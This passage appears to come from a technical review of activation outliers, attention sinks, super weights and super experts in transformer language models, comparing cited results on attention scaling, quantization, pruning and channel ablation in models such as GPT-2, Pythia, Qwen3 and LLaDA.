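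| Change to attention | Can it shrink a head's output without a sink? | Activation outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Present |
| Add a fixed vector to the output | No | Present |
| Add a vector whose strength depends on context | No | Present |
| Add a learned key and value inside the softmax | Yes | Absent |
| Multiply the output by a factor that depends on context | Yes | Absent |

The extra key and value work because they can take some of the attention, so that the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. Outliers disappeared only in the two versions that could scale down a head's output, which supports the idea that outliers serve to scale attention. The wider claim that the softmax is the root cause of all systematic outliers rests partly on a theoretical argument about how gradients make weights grow, and comparing these five models does not test that argument directly.

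Explicit scaling also made GPT-2 much easier to compress:

| Version of GPT-2 | Uncompressed perplexity | 8-bit weights | Smallest half of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
| With scaling | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

The 8-bit result suggests that scaling narrowed the range of the weights, although the plots in *Systematic Outliers* show only activations. The pruning result cannot come from the loss of a super weight, because removing the smallest half of the weights keeps the largest. More likely, the ordinary model lost small weights that multiply massive activations. These weights would be sensitive without being entrywise outliers.

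Evidence from other architectures supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues found that a gate controlled by the current hidden state removed both attention sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. Fixed gates and gates controlled only by the token's position or identity did not, which fits the idea that the scaling has to respond to context. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* also reports that gating reduced both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives each attention head a learnable sink score, so the head does not need to use a real token as a sink.

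An attention sink does not always require a massive activation. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a model trained with a modified attention mask had much smaller hidden states than an ordinary model but a stronger sink at the first token. This may help explain why Llama-7B kept its attention sinks after Yu and colleagues deleted its super weight.

### When outliers form, and whether their positions matter

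Large weights can appear early in training. The outlier that Ding tracked in Pythia-70m had emerged by step 5,000, less than 4% of the way through the run. It was then 9.8 times the 99th percentile of weight magnitudes, rising to 14.3 times by the end. The weight grew by about a fifth over that period, so much of the increase came from a fall in the 99th percentile. These figures don't show whether the model had come to depend on the weight.

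McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found similar timing for channels, another name for the coordinates of the hidden state. In Pythia-410m, the three channels with the largest values at the end of training had already reached the top three places by about step 4,000 of 143,000. But in three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the top three channels were completely different:

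| Run of Pythia-410m | Largest channels at the attention sink |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

McClendon and colleagues tracked channels rather than weights, but a super weight's row determines which channel it writes to, so the row probably varies between runs too. They also found that training rebuilt a massive activation after they removed it. Its peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, an optimizer setting that continually shrinks the weights, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak.

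McClendon and colleagues propose that the overall size of the sink token's hidden state matters, rather than any single channel. Normalization divides by this size, which also reduces the gradient that reaches the token during training. When they removed large channels one at a time from a model with 51 million parameters, the gradient changed in line with the hidden state's overall size, whichever channel they removed. The largest channel accounted for only about 5% of that size. They caution that this may not apply to fully trained models, in which a few channels are much larger than the rest.

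These findings help explain why large entries line up with individual coordinates, even though much of the network would work equally well in rotated ones. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this alignment to the Adam family of optimizers, which rescale the gradient separately for each coordinate. They also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, that lacks the usual activation outliers.

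The role of a super weight therefore seems to belong to a circuit rather than to one special position. Training with a different seed would probably put the circuit elsewhere, and a model with explicit scaling may not need it. The repair of OLMo-1B in *Superweight Surgery* also suggests that other weights in the same row can take over much of the super weight's role.

The evidence for this view is still indirect. A stronger test would train two models large enough for super weights to normally appear, differing only in whether they have explicit scaling, and run the deletion search on both. If the scaled model had no critical weight, the super weight would be one way of meeting a need that the architecture creates. In sparse-plus-low-rank methods, the position of a large entry in S would then show where one training run put a function, not that the function requires a sparse part.

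### Super experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced massive activations in several of these models to a very small number of experts, which they call super experts. A super expert must be in a layer where massive activations form, and its largest down-projection output must be in the top 0.5% across all experts and more than a tenth of the model's maximum.

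| Model | Super experts removed | WikiText2 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% on nine tasks |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% on nine tasks |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% on nine tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6% → 1.8% on five reasoning tasks |

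Removing random experts changed these averages by less than 0.2 points. Removing all the super experts from Qwen3 also eliminated its massive activations. A stricter control would remove ordinary experts that process the same tokens, since a random expert may rarely process the attention sink.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern to OLMo-7B. Its perplexity rose by only 56%, but it could no longer solve any problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Perplexity alone can therefore badly underestimate the damage from a deletion. It measures how well a model predicts each token after correct text, whereas a model writing a long solution has many chances to make mistakes and then build on them.

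These findings concern whole experts, and removing Qwen3's three super experts disables roughly 14 million weights, or about 0.046% of the model. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), published by the company Ceramic AI, reports a search for single critical weights in several mixture-of-experts models, using a version of Yu and colleagues' method. Every model had candidate weights, but only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Qwen3's three critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

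Wesel's tests do not support the broad claim, suggested by the paper's title, that newer models are less fragile. They compare mixture-of-experts models with older results for dense models and include no new dense models. Qwen3, a recent model, failed the test. Su and colleagues' results show that a model can depend heavily on one expert, as Mixtral does, whether or not it depends on any single weight.

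The search may also have missed some critical weights. Wesel reports that activation spikes remained after the candidates were removed, so the candidates were not the only source. Several weights in the same expert could produce the spikes together, in which case deleting one would do little harm. The accuracy tests used only 570 MMLU questions, and Qwen3 still scored above chance on them even though its written answers were nonsense.

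Wesel suggests that most of these models avoid super weights because training penalizes them for sending too many tokens to the same expert. Qwen3 applies this penalty over much larger batches, which lets its experts specialize more. Wesel did not test this explanation, and Su and colleagues found super experts in DeepSeek and Mixtral models as well.

The link between super weights and attention sinks also seems to vary between models. Wesel found that deleting Qwen3's super weights reduced attention to the first token, which Yu and colleagues did not find in Llama-7B. Su and colleagues report that removing super experts makes attention sinks collapse.

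### A dominant channel in LLaDA-8B

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) reports a different kind of dependence in LLaDA-8B, a model that starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Hidden-state channel 3848 has very large values at every token through the first half of the network, whereas massive activations in ordinary language models usually affect only a few tokens.

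On a small set of GSM8K problems, zeroing this channel reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 83% to 0% and made the model repeat the same word. Zeroing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only from 83% to 79%. Conzelmann and colleagues say that left-to-right models of similar size have no comparable weakness. But deleting Mistral-7B's single super weight, which also acts through one channel, destroys that model. The channel they zeroed in Llama may not have been the one that carries its massive activation, especially if they ranked channels by their average over all tokens.

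Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's unusual behaviour to the way diffusion models learn. To test this, they trained two models with 160 million parameters that differed only in their training objective. Like LLaDA, the diffusion model had similar early layers, but it had no dominant channel. They say the model was too small for outliers to appear. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because Ding found isolated large weights in Pythia-160m, which has the same architecture, and McClendon and colleagues found dominant channels in Pythia-410m. The evidence that diffusion training creates such a channel therefore still comes from only one large model.

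LLaDA also shows that a model can depend on an outlier without being hard to quantize. When Conzelmann and colleagues quantized it to 3 bits using GPTQ with no sparse part, its GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 64.7 points under the same quantization, even though deleting its largest channel had done little harm.
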